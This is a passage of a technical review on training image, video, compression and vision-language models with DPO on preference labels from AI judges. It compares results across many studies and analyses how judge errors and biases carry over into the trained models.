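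Zhao and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the results with reward models. No people took part in the evaluation.

| Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.33 | 0.173 | 0.2622 |
| 100,000 with human labels | 20.66 | 0.278 | 0.2650 |
| The same 100,000, relabelled by ImageReward | 20.45 | 0.391 | 0.2645 |
| 200,000 with human labels | 20.74 | 0.364 | 0.2657 |
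| 100,000 with human labels, then 100,000 from RPO | 20.75 | 0.440 | 0.2663 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that RPO makes training more data-efficient, because adding 100,000 of its pairs improved the model more than adding another 100,000 human-labelled ones. Most of the advantage is on ImageReward, which also appears to have been used to choose the preferred image in each RPO pair. Labelling with ImageReward can itself raise that score. Relabelling the same pictures with ImageReward raised the trained model's ImageReward score from 0.278 to 0.391, while its PickScore fell. On PickScore, RPO and the extra human labels were almost equal. Matching human labels would still be useful, since RPO pairs need no human labelling, but it is a smaller claim than greater data efficiency. The *DeDPO* result with 75% synthetic labels also relies on learned metrics and an AI judge.

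The best human-measured gain on a recent generator comes from online reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes, and the other from a VLM that checked each picture against a list of requirements. In blind comparisons on the Arena website, the model's Elo rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to beating the original model about 60% of the time. Because so much of the reward came from human votes, the result is only weak evidence about training on VLM labels alone.

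### Image compression with VLIC

Judging is easier in image compression than in text-to-image generation because the judge can compare each output with the original picture. In *VLIC* (Sargent, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns a picture into a short code and a diffusion decoder turns the code back into a picture. At the lower of the system's two settings, 0.07 bits per pixel, a 256 × 256 picture takes less than 600 bytes. The decoder has to invent some of the missing detail, and it invents different detail each time because it starts from random noise. Two decodings of the same code make a preference pair.

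A VLM could help here because people notice a distorted face or an altered word much more than a change in the texture of grass, while a simple pixel-by-pixel measure treats these errors alike. Under the judging prompt, a distortion that changes a picture's meaning therefore matters more than one that changes its texture.

#### How a pair gets its label

Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the original and the two reconstructions, describes their flaws, and gives a rating from −5 (A is much better) to 5 (B is much better). It then rates the pair in the opposite order. Sargent and colleagues correct the second rating for the change of order and add it to the first, and the sign of the sum counts as one vote. They collect three votes with different random seeds and take the majority.

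If Gemini prefers A by 4 points in one order and B by 1 point in the other, the usual swap rule records a tie, but here the two scores are summed and A gets the vote. If a judge always prefers the first picture by the same amount, the scores sum to zero and no vote is recorded.

The last check uses LPIPS, a small network trained to predict how similar two images look to people. LPIPS compares both reconstructions with the original, and the pair is used for training only if LPIPS and Gemini rate the same reconstruction as better.

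DPO training runs for 8,000 steps, with about 2,560 new pairs generated from the current model every 250 steps. That comes to roughly 80,000 pairs before the LPIPS filter and, at six calls per pair, nearly 500,000 calls to Gemini. Training continues on slightly older pairs while Gemini labels the new ones. Sargent and colleagues report that fresh pairs worked better than a fixed set. They also kept the original training loss as a second term, which let them train for longer before the model diverged.

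#### Accuracy and human ratings

Sargent and colleagues tested the judge on BAPPS, a public dataset of human similarity judgments, and on 5,401 comparisons of compressed pictures that they collected themselves. For the human baseline, they compared one person's answer with the average of the others.

| Judge | BAPPS | Compressed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One held-out person | 74.0% | 72.2% |
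| LPIPS | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 83.8% |

Gemini matched LPIPS on BAPPS without any training for the task, even though LPIPS and BAPPS come from the same research project. LPIPS was clearly better on the compressed images. Both models beat the held-out human rater on those images, which Sargent and colleagues attribute to noise in individual human judgments when the reconstructions are very close to the original.

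The 83.8% probably overstates Gemini's accuracy on the training pairs, because the test included outputs from different compression systems. When Gemini compared two nearly identical reconstructions of a mouse, it preferred the second one shown and gave detailed reasons. After the images were swapped, it again gave detailed reasons for preferring the second.

For the main evaluation, people compared reconstructions of everyday photos from the MS-COCO dataset, giving 15,705 ratings in total across all the systems. These are the Elo scores for two versions of VLIC, both trained with DPO:

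| Bits per pixel | Labels from Gemini and LPIPS | Labels from LPIPS only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 858 | 838 |
| 0.21 | 1112 | 1103 |

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and a lead of 9 points about 51%, though Sargent and colleagues call the improvement noticeable. The scores have no error margins, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. It makes sense that Gemini helped more at 0.07 bits per pixel, where the two reconstructions differ more and its verdicts are less noisy.

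VLIC generally did better than three other compression systems, HiFiC, PerCo and HFD. It did worse than a fourth, PO-ELIC, on a test set of 30 high-resolution images. These results depend on VLIC's whole design, so they don't isolate the effect of the judge.

#### Whether combining Gemini with LPIPS helped

The paper describes the combination as superior to using either Gemini or LPIPS alone. The human ratings compare it only with LPIPS. For Gemini alone, the evidence is an ablation, a test that removes one part of the method at a time, and it uses only automatic metrics:

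| Version | FD-DINO (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 67.83 | 2.31 | 0.278 | 21.68 |
| Gemini without LPIPS | 67.68 | 2.10 | 0.280 | 21.29 |
| No majority vote over seeds | 68.36 | 2.15 | 0.280 | 21.53 |
| No DPO | 82.31 | 2.40 | 0.300 | 21.27 |

FD-DINO and FID compare the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of the originals, and PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel error. DPO improved all four metrics, with a large gain on FD-DINO. But using Gemini alone gave slightly better results than the full method on FD-DINO and FID, and slightly worse results on LPIPS and PSNR. LPIPS had helped to label the full method's pairs, so it favours that version, and Sargent and colleagues consider PSNR the least important of their metrics. When discussing the table, they call the two versions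 comparable, which fits the numbers better than "superior" does. Requiring agreement with a different kind of metric may still be a sensible safeguard, but this test doesn't show that it improved the pictures.

The majority vote over seeds made little difference either, although it triples the number of Gemini calls. More votes did raise Gemini's accuracy on BAPPS, up to a point.

Another experiment compared reconstructions by their text instead of their visual similarity to the original. The VLM read the text in the original and in each reconstruction, and the reconstruction whose text needed fewer letter changes to match the original won. The model being trained learned to smudge out all text. If a sign reads OPEN, illegible text counts as four missing letters, while a long string of wrong letters can require more changes. This is a clear case of reward exploitation under DPO in a system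 that kept collecting fresh verdicts. A different formula for counting the changes gave slightly better text on average, but the difference was hard to see.

### Video and the bias towards little motion

Video generators produce clean clips more reliably when movement is slow. Of two videos generated from independent noise, one may be almost still and free of errors, while the other shows the requested dance with a distorted arm. People tend to choose the still one. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag et al., 2025) calls this motion bias, and the generator learns it through DPO.

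They first trained a video model on ordinary pairs with human labels. Its score for amount of movement fell from 0.680 to 0.535, although its other scores improved. In Du and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO increased movement instead, but the preferred video in each pair was real. The choice of pairs seems to determine whether movement increases or decreases.

#### Aligned pairs and one-second labels

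To remove the bias, Wu and colleagues start both videos from the same real one. They mix it with two different samples of noise and have the generator remove the noise from each mixture:

$$x^{(i)} = (1-\eta)\,x_{\text{real}} + \eta\,\epsilon^{(i)}, \qquad i = 1, 2$$

Here η is the share of noise, between 0.65 and 0.8. This method skips the early steps of generation, which settle the overall movement, so both videos keep the real video's movement and differ mainly in details such as hands and faces. RPO's edited pictures also keep much of the original composition. *Di3PO* (2026) explains that this can help because the model can't identify which difference led to the preference if the winner and loser have different backgrounds or layouts.

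The two videos in a pair need the same noise level, η. When Wu and colleagues used different values, people usually preferred the video made with less noise. The DPO loss fell quickly, but the generated videos didn't improve. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise traces of the noise level instead of the errors people disliked. Curci and colleagues proposed the same kind of explanation for text.

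Training on aligned pairs preserved movement much better than training on ordinary pairs but gave lower visual quality, partly because aligned pairs are less varied. Wu and colleagues also argue that DPO can damage the parts that both videos got right. To check this, they blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each of 5,195 real images and measured the errors of Flux, an open image model, outside the patch. These errors were larger for the blurred images and grew with the amount of blur. DPO pushes up the error on the losing video, so it could make the model worse in regions where nothing was wrong.

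The remedy is to label each second of the video separately. In more than 60% of pairs, each video was better for at least part of the time. A single label for the whole video would treat some of the loser's good seconds as bad. DenseDPO instead uses the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\Big(-\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_f l_f\,(d_f^{1} - d_f^{2})\Big)$$

where lₓ, written with the second f in place of x, is 1 if the first video wins that second, −1 if the other video wins, and 0 for a tie. The two d terms are the changes in the generator's error on that second, measured against the reference model. Tied seconds drop out of the sum.

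With human labels, the results on 128 prompts about difficult movement were as follows:

| Training pairs | Match to text | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| Aligned pairs, one label each | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Aligned pairs, a label for each second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

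These scores come from VisionReward, a VLM fine-tuned on human judgments of images and videos. People also compared the models trained on human labels, and found much more movement in DenseDPO's videos than in ordinary DPO's, with about the same quality otherwise. DenseDPO needed labels for 10,000 pairs instead of 30,000, but labelling each second of video took about as much time overall.

To test whether the advantage came only from labellers being more accurate on short clips, Wu and colleagues combined the one-second labels into a single majority label for each pair and trained on these majority labels. The results were about the same as with ordinary whole-video labels, so the advantage came from using the separate labels in the loss.

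#### GPT o3 as the labeller

One-second clips are also easier for a VLM. GPT o3, an OpenAI model, received eight frames per second from each video and chose the one with fewer visual errors, or a tie. Applying the usual two-order rule raised its accuracy on short clips by around 10%. The table shows agreement with human labels:

| Judge | One-second clips | Five-second videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
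| GPT o3 | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, majority vote over one-second clips | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| VideoReward | 71.9% | 59.7% |

Excluding ties, GPT o3's accuracy on whole videos was close to chance. If ties were counted as misses, some of its errors came from caution rather than bad guesses. Voting over the clips removed most of the problem, but accuracy was still below the 84% expected from a majority vote of five independent verdicts that are each 70% accurate. Part of the shortfall arises because the better video can change from one second to the next. GPT o3 probably also repeats some mistakes throughout a video.

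Wu and colleagues then trained models on the judges' labels for aligned pairs:

| Labels | Match to text | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisionReward, whole video | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| GPT o3, whole video | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| GPT o3, each second | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, each second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

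The model trained on GPT o3's one-second labels came close to the one trained on human labels, but it needed 55,000 labelled pairs rather than 10,000. Each GPT o3 label was therefore less useful than a human one, though GPT o3 may still give similar results for less money, which is what most developers care about.

The larger weakness is that people never judged the models trained on VLM labels. All of these scores came from VisionReward, which has a motion bias of its own. When Wu and colleagues replaced a video with one of its frames held for the full length, VisionReward scored the frozen version higher than the original about 70% of the time. VideoReward, the reward model of Liu and colleagues, did so less than 21% of the time.

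This bias may not distort the table much. VisionReward scores several aspects of a video and combines them with weights learned from human preferences. Wu and colleagues trace the bias to those weights, and the table reports the aspect scores before they are combined. GPT o3's one-second labels also produced better VisionReward scores than VisionReward's own labels did, which is encouraging because a model trained on a metric's own labels would normally have an advantage on that metric. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because only GPT o3's labels covered each second separately.

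#### Flipped labels and fewer labels

Wu and colleagues also changed the human labels to see how much their accuracy and number mattered. VisionReward again measured the results.

| One-second human labels | Match to text | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as many | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.682 |
| Standard set | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
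| 20% flipped at random | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Half as many | 0.806 | 0.305 | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| 40% flipped at random | 0.782 | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.668 |

Label quality may matter more than quantity, at least when the noise is heavy. Flipping 40% of the labels did more damage than removing half of them on every score except movement, but flipping 20% did less. Movement barely changed in any of the tests, probably because the aligned pairs already held it nearly constant.

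GPT o3's labels differed from people's on about 30% of the clips, a rate between the two levels of label flipping. The model trained on its labels, with 5.5 times as many videos, scored 0.842 on match to text, about the same as the model trained on the standard set with 20% of labels flipped. The extra videos seem to have made up for some of the errors. But GPT o3's mistakes weren't all random. It could detect distorted faces and limbs but couldn't interpret complex movements such as cartwheels or tennis, partly because one second is too short to show the whole action.

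## Results for models that describe and answer questions about images

A judge can find a mistake in text about a picture only by comparing the text with the picture, whereas a distorted arm in a video is visible in the video itself. Suppose a user uploads a photo of three red apples beside a sign that reads OPEN and asks for a description. One answer mentions the apples and the sign in a plain sentence. Another is longer and more vivid, but adds a steaming cup of coffee that isn't in the photo. A judge that gives more weight to the writing than to the photo will choose the second answer, and DPO will then make such inventions more likely.

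Much of the preference training for these models aims to reduce hallucinations, which are details the model invents. The generator writes text, so training can use the ordinary DPO loss. Most of the studies use β = 0.1.

### Early training with closed judges

The GPT-4V ratings used to train Silkie covered 82,400 instructions and produced 399,400 preference pairs. Labelling cost about $0.004 per instruction. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. The generator, Qwen-VL-Chat, improved on all six benchmark scores in the main comparison. Its score rose from 40.0 to 42.5 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, and from 2.89 to 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers for hallucination.

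*VLFeedback* also tested cheaper ways to choose the winner, and supervised training on GPT-4V's own answers:

| Training | MME perception | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,439 | 45.7 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's ratings | 1,540 | 49.9 |
| DPO, longest answer wins | 1,334 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer always wins | 1,210 | 45.9 |
| Supervised, GPT-4V's answers | 1,583 | 50.7 |

GPT-4V was one of the twelve models that wrote the answers, and it rated its own answers 4.70 on average, against 3.95 for those of the next best model. The ratings must have carried information beyond a preference for GPT-4V's answers, because always naming GPT-4V's answer the winner worked badly. This weakens the suspicion that Silkie mainly learned to imitate GPT-4V. Supervised imitation did slightly better than DPO on these two measures, but it lowered the scores for mathematical and expert-level reasoning, which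 DPO raised.

A smaller experiment compared 1,400 of these GPT-4V pairs with 1,400 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections. Training on the human data reduced hallucination but lowered the MM-Vet score, while training on the GPT-4V data raised the MM-Vet score and hardly changed hallucination. The subject matter may explain this difference better than the labeller does, because the human data dealt only with hallucination and the GPT-4V data covered many tasks.

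Li, Lin and Pei (2024), in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, tried to restore the language ability that LLaVA-1.5-13B had lost in visual training. This VLM is built on the language model Vicuna, and visual training had lowered its score on MT-Bench, a text-only chat test, from 6.57 to 5.99. They had LLaVA write four answers to each of 5,084 questions about images, and Gemini Pro rated them. Each preference pair consisted of the highest-rated answer and one rated at least two points lower. They avoided GPT-4V as the judge because GPT-4 grades several of the benchmarks.

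DPO raised the MT-Bench score to 6.73, above Vicuna's, and the MM-Vet score from 36.3 to 41.2. The score on MM-Bench, a multiple-choice test of visual knowledge, fell from 67.4 to 66.8. Supervised training on the best answers alone reached only 6.22 on MT-Bench, and imitating Gemini's answers lowered the score to 5.01.

To check the labels, Li and colleagues flipped some of them at random. The MT-Bench score fell to 6.35 with 25% flipped and 6.26 with 50% flipped, which they take as evidence that the labels were good. But with half flipped, the labels carry no information about which answer was better, yet the model kept about a third of its gain. Some of the improvement apparently didn't depend on Gemini's judgments, unless it was noise from running each benchmark once. Gemini's scores correlated below 0.1 with human preferences on 500 examples from an earlier dataset. Li and colleagues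 attribute this to the subjectivity of the human labels, but a poor judge would also produce a low correlation.

### Checking one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the closed judge with an open one and gave it an easier job. The generator writes several answers to the same question from different random seeds. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "there are three apples", and each claim becomes a yes/no question. The judge answers these questions from the picture, and a claim fails if "no" is more probable than "yes". An answer's score is then

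$$S(y) = -\,\#\{\text{claims } c \text{ in } y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\}$$

and the answer with the higher score wins. The description with the invented coffee scores −1 and loses to the plain one, which scores 0.

This rule gives no credit for true claims, so "Some fruit on a table" also scores 0 and would beat a detailed description with one mistake. Yu and colleagues drop pairs with very short winners until winners and losers differ in length by less than one word on average. That removes length as a cue, but a long answer can still be vague.

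One experiment compared several kinds of label by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same amount of data with each. Before this training, 54.5% of the model's descriptions on Object HalBench mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture.

| Labels | People agreed with the label | Descriptions with an invented object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34B judge, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 12B judge, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
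| 34B judge, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie's data) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Agreement here includes cases where people thought the two answers equally good, so even 66.7% is generous. Training on the 34-billion-parameter judge's ratings of whole answers barely helped, but training on its checks of claims helped a lot. GPT-4V's labels worked less well than the 12B judge's despite higher agreement, perhaps because other models had written most of the answers in the dataset GPT-4V labeled.

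Another experiment supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues replaced the winners in their pairs with human-written ones, which were more accurate, and the share of descriptions with an invented object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect the generator learned superficial differences between human and model writing. Curci and colleagues suggested that a model may learn a similar shortcut when text pairs always come from the same two models.

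The full method ran for four rounds, with 4,000 instructions per round and at most two pairs per instruction. It lowered the Object HalBench figure from 54.5% to 10.5%. People also checked 146 answers and found hallucinations in 44.5% of them, down from 67.1%. The automatic test counts only common objects, so it shows a much larger improvement than the human check. A 12-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers also improved, with its hallucination rate in the human check falling from 52.7% to 35.6%. This suggests that a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the generator if the questions are simple enough.

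### LLaVA-Critic and human feedback

In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an open judge to compare whole answers. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, on 113,000 examples of judging. GPT-4o supplied most of the scores and the written reasons. The generator, also LLaVA-OneVision, wrote five answers per question, and the judge compared every pair in both orders. An answer's total was the sum of its scores relative to the other four, minus the sum of their scores relative to it. This cancels any constant bonus for one position, as in VLIC. The answers with the highest and lowest totals formed the DPO pair, and the process ran three times.

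The comparison that matters most for replacing people is with the reward model from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project that collected human preferences. Both judges labelled answers for the same DPO procedure. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter generator on four of the six benchmarks:

| Source of the labels | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
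| No DPO | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, no judge training | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
| Reward model from human feedback | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |

LLaVA-Critic beat the human-feedback reward model on five of the six benchmarks and lost on the sixth, which measures hallucination. With a 72-billion-parameter generator and judge, it won on all six. So a VLM judge can be at least as useful for training as one reward model built on human labels.

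LLaVA-Critic's training data included 9,400 human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF and 5,700 human corrections from RLHF-V, so the results don't show that the human labels were unnecessary. The benchmarks also favour LLaVA-Critic because they use GPT models as graders, and it was trained to reproduce GPT-4o's scores using the grading instructions from four of the six benchmarks. Human ratings of the final answers would have been a fairer test.

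### Whether a better judge gives a better student

The untrained judge in the table is the generator's own starting model, and training on its preferences produced most of the improvement. On a set of human choices without ties, it agreed with the human choice 64.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% for LLaVA-Critic. Using the untrained judge raised the generator's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild by 7.9 points, and using LLaVA-Critic instead raised it by a further 1.7.

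UnifiedReward, a judge that also starts from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, gives a sharper contrast. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained it on about 236,000 preference examples covering images and video. It got 66.1% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench right, compared with 46.9% for LLaVA-Critic. They used it to choose 14,000 DPO pairs for the same generator, drawing questions from the same source as LLaVA-Critic:

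| Labels | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MMHal-Bench | MathVista | TextVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | 90.3 | 3.19 | 62.6 | 80.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 3.91 | 63.2 | 79.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 101.4 | 4.01 | 62.9 | 79.5 |

Wang and colleagues say their judge gave better results on every benchmark, but it did not on MathVista. The gains are small for a judge that was 19 points more accurate, and they may not all come from the judge, since the method for choosing pairs also changed. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, LLaVA-Critic scored only 38.5%, worse than guessing, yet the model trained on its preferences hallucinated much less. The benchmark's pairs are hard to judge, while the best and worst of several answers probably differ more clearly. A benchmark score can therefore understate how useful a judge is in training.

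Training helped most with open-ended answers. UnifiedReward's labels raised a video model's accuracy on MSRVTT, a set of questions about short clips, from 52.8% to 65.0%. On the multiple-choice test Video-MME, accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 63.5%. Learning to judge may also help a model directly. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trained a VLM on 40,000 judging examples and reports that the model's own answers improved significantly.

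These studies suggest that a judge has to be good enough to identify the better answer in fairly easy pairs, and that further accuracy helps less. The main exception is claim-by-claim judging, where moving from a 12B to a 34B judge substantially reduced hallucination.

### Fewer hallucinations and general ability

A generator can avoid false claims by making fewer claims, so a lower hallucination rate may hide a loss elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues tested the RLAIF-V model alongside LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on LLaVA-Critic's labels:

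| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench | MME perception | MM-Vet | WildVision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.94 | 1,511 | 31.1 | 20.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.04 | 1,363 | 26.7 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 2.07 | 1,500 | 32.2 | 29.2 |

RLAIF-V reduced hallucination far more but made the model worse on the other three tests. Yu and colleagues had reported no such decline. They measured general ability with MMStar, on which their model improved. In June 2026, *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, by Nam and Jeong, reported larger declines. On CV-Bench, a test of visual perception, the RLAIF-V model scored 42.4, compared with 61.9 for the original model.

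The paper's own method, ViPSy, avoided these losses. The generator describes a photo several times, and an image model draws a new picture from each description. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists what each drawing has in common with the photo and combines the lists into a hint. If a description wrongly mentions the cup of coffee, the cup will appear in that drawing but not in the photo, so it shouldn't enter the hint. The generator then writes new descriptions with the hint in its prompt, and the judge picks the most and least accurate. DPO trains the generator on this pair without the hint, so it has to learn to find the same details in the photo itself.

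On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ViPSy lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 51.3% to 4.0% and raised the CV-Bench score from 61.9 to 64.4. The main comparison omits how much of each picture the descriptions covered, so some of the improvement could come from saying less. The VLM judge may not be essential, because SENTINEL, which checks objects with detection models, lowered that share to 5.3% in the same comparison, though it left the CV-Bench score unchanged.

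Most of these hallucination results come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that makes many errors, so the gains on current models are probably smaller. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Qwen3-VL and human-labelled pairs. Its online reinforcement learning method, in which the generator and a critic discuss each pair, had a better average than DPO at both 4 and 8 billion parameters.

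### Pairs made without a judge

Some preference pairs for these models involve no ranking. The rejected answer is a good answer with a mistake added, as in the training of some judges. Reviews don't always distinguish these pairs from judged ones. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, list POVID under machine ranking, but POVID uses GPT-4V to write false answers, so the label is known in advance. *DA-DPO* (2026) uses 180,000 pairs in which either a model wrote the rejected answer from a weakened image or a language model filled it with errors.

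Constructed preference pairs work best where the right answer is certain. In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) train vision-language models to reason across several images. For one task, a program draws random shapes in each image, records how many there are, and generates a question about the total across some of the images. The preferred response contains the correct total from these counts, so a judge could not improve on the label.

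For general descriptions, pairs built by inserting mistakes have mostly reduced hallucination less than pairs chosen by a judge. In Yu and colleagues' tests, POVID's model invented an object in 48.1% of descriptions, against 10.5% for RLAIF-V. Nam and Jeong measured 31.6% for POVID on nominally the same benchmark, so small differences between papers aren't reliable evidence. Built pairs probably do less well because the inserted mistakes aren't ones the generator would have made itself.

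A judge can also check pairs that someone else has built. In November 2026, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, in *Beyond Seeing*, took 8,386 existing pairs and had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini examine them. A pair passed if either judge approved it, and 93% passed. An open model tried to repair the winners in the rest, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the repairs. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

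| Training | Descriptions with an invented object | AMBER coverage | POPE F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.0% | 51.7 | 84.18 |
| DPO, pairs as released | 37.7% | 49.9 | 83.88 |
| DPO with judges and repairs | 36.0% | 49.6 | 83.87 |

Coverage measures how much of the picture a description mentions, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present. Scores on both fell slightly after training. On POPE, the model's "yes" answers were correct more often, but it missed more objects, which is consistent with the model becoming more cautious.

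The judges added very little to plain DPO, and the version with judges also used a different loss, which sets a wider margin for serious errors. When Alqahtani and colleagues gave the judges two worked examples, the judges rejected 15% of the pairs instead of 7%, and the trained model invented objects more often (40.3%). Each version was run only once, so differences of this size could be chance.

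## How judge errors pass into the trained model

DPO trains on wrong verdicts exactly as it trains on right ones, so the harm depends on the pattern of the mistakes. Suppose two judges each get 20% of their verdicts wrong, one at random and the other when the worse picture has richer colour. Both would score 80% on a benchmark, but the random errors mostly weaken what the generator learns, while the colour errors train it to make richer colours.

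### Random label noise

Suppose people prefer apple picture A to picture C 90% of the time, and 20% of the recorded verdicts then flip at random. A is now the recorded winner in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of verdicts. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that DPO learns this 74% and not the original 90%. For a true preference p and a flip rate η, the learned preference is

$$p_{\text{learned}} = p + (1-2p)\,\eta$$

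The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), fall from 2.20 to 1.05. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap, so the generator learns only about half of the true gap between A and C. It still learns that A is better, because the learned preference stays on the correct side of 50% as long as fewer than half of the verdicts flip.

Judge errors shrink strong preferences the most. When 20% of verdicts are flipped, the log-odds of a 99% preference fall by about 70%, compared with about 40% for a 60% preference.

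This theorem describes a model fitted to unlimited data. In practice, most pairs have a single verdict, and a model that trains long enough can fit each flipped verdict individually. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. With plain DPO, the model's summaries won 63.0% of comparisons when trained on the original labels, 56.8% with 20% of the labels flipped, and 49.6% with 40% flipped. With 20% flipped, training for three passes over the data instead of one lowered the win rate further, to 48.6%. But in the video experiments with one-second labels, flipping 20% of the labels at random did little damage.

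More data can make up for random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse a loss that corrects for a known rate ε of flipped labels. Their bounds imply that training with this loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

### Systematic judge bias

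Suppose that 10% of the apple generator's pictures have saturated colour, and that the judge picks the saturated picture 55% of the time when two pictures are otherwise equally good. The reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At the DPO optimum, the odds of saturated colour grow by a factor of e^(0.2/β), which is about 7.4 when β = 0.1. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.82, so the share of pictures with saturated colour rises from 10% to about 45%.

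The same calculation for other biases, always starting from 10%, gives:

| How often the judge picks the saturated picture | Saturated outputs at β = 0.5 | Saturated outputs at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 12% | 20% |
| 55% | 14% | 45% |
| 60% | 20% | 86% |

The two-order rule can make this worse. If the judge's two answers vary independently, the judge picks the saturated picture twice in 30% of cases and the other picture twice in 20%. Among the pairs the rule keeps, the preference for saturation therefore rises from 55% to 60%. The rule strengthens real preferences in the same way, so its effect is like halving β.

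Collecting more labels makes the bias easier to learn rather than removing it. With 100 verdicts, a 55% preference rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the bias is barely distinguishable from chance. With 10,000 verdicts, the standard error is half a point, and the generator can learn the bias reliably. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about reward models trained on human raters who share the same working conditions.

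The labels alone also can't show whether the preference is a bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that any set of verdicts can be explained equally well by the feature making an output better or by every annotator favouring it by the same amount for no good reason. Disagreements between annotators show who is more biased than whom, but not how much bias they all share, and a pipeline with one VLM judge has no such disagreements. Distinguishing bias from quality therefore requires other information, such as human labels or a decision about how often the feature should appear.

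Ferrara and colleagues also measured the amplification in a language model. They added a signature to the end of each answer in a preference dataset, with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators with a bias towards some names. The average bias was about 1.0 in log-odds. An annotator with this bias would choose the answer with the favoured signature 73% of the time when two answers were equally good. Before training, the model used favoured and other signatures equally often. After DPO, it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

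The 45% in the apple example is not a forecast for a real image generator. It assumes that:

- Training reaches the DPO optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, and diffusion models use an approximate loss in which β has a different scale.
- The judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the same bias on every prompt.
- Saturated colour has no connection with anything else the judge cares about. If saturated pictures also tend to have the wrong number of apples, those verdicts push the other way.
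- Each prompt produces saturated pictures 10% of the time. If one prompt in ten always produced them and the rest never did, no pair would contain the contrast and DPO would have nothing to amplify.

### DeDPO and the use of a few human labels

A small set of human labels can show where a judge goes wrong, and *DeDPO* (February 2026) uses such labels to correct the training loss of image generators. It started with 5,000 human-labelled pairs of generated images, kept the human labels on 1,250, and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B label the other 3,750. On a held-out sample, the model's labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs.

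They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and SDXL on these labels. The scores come from the reward models PickScore and HPSv2:

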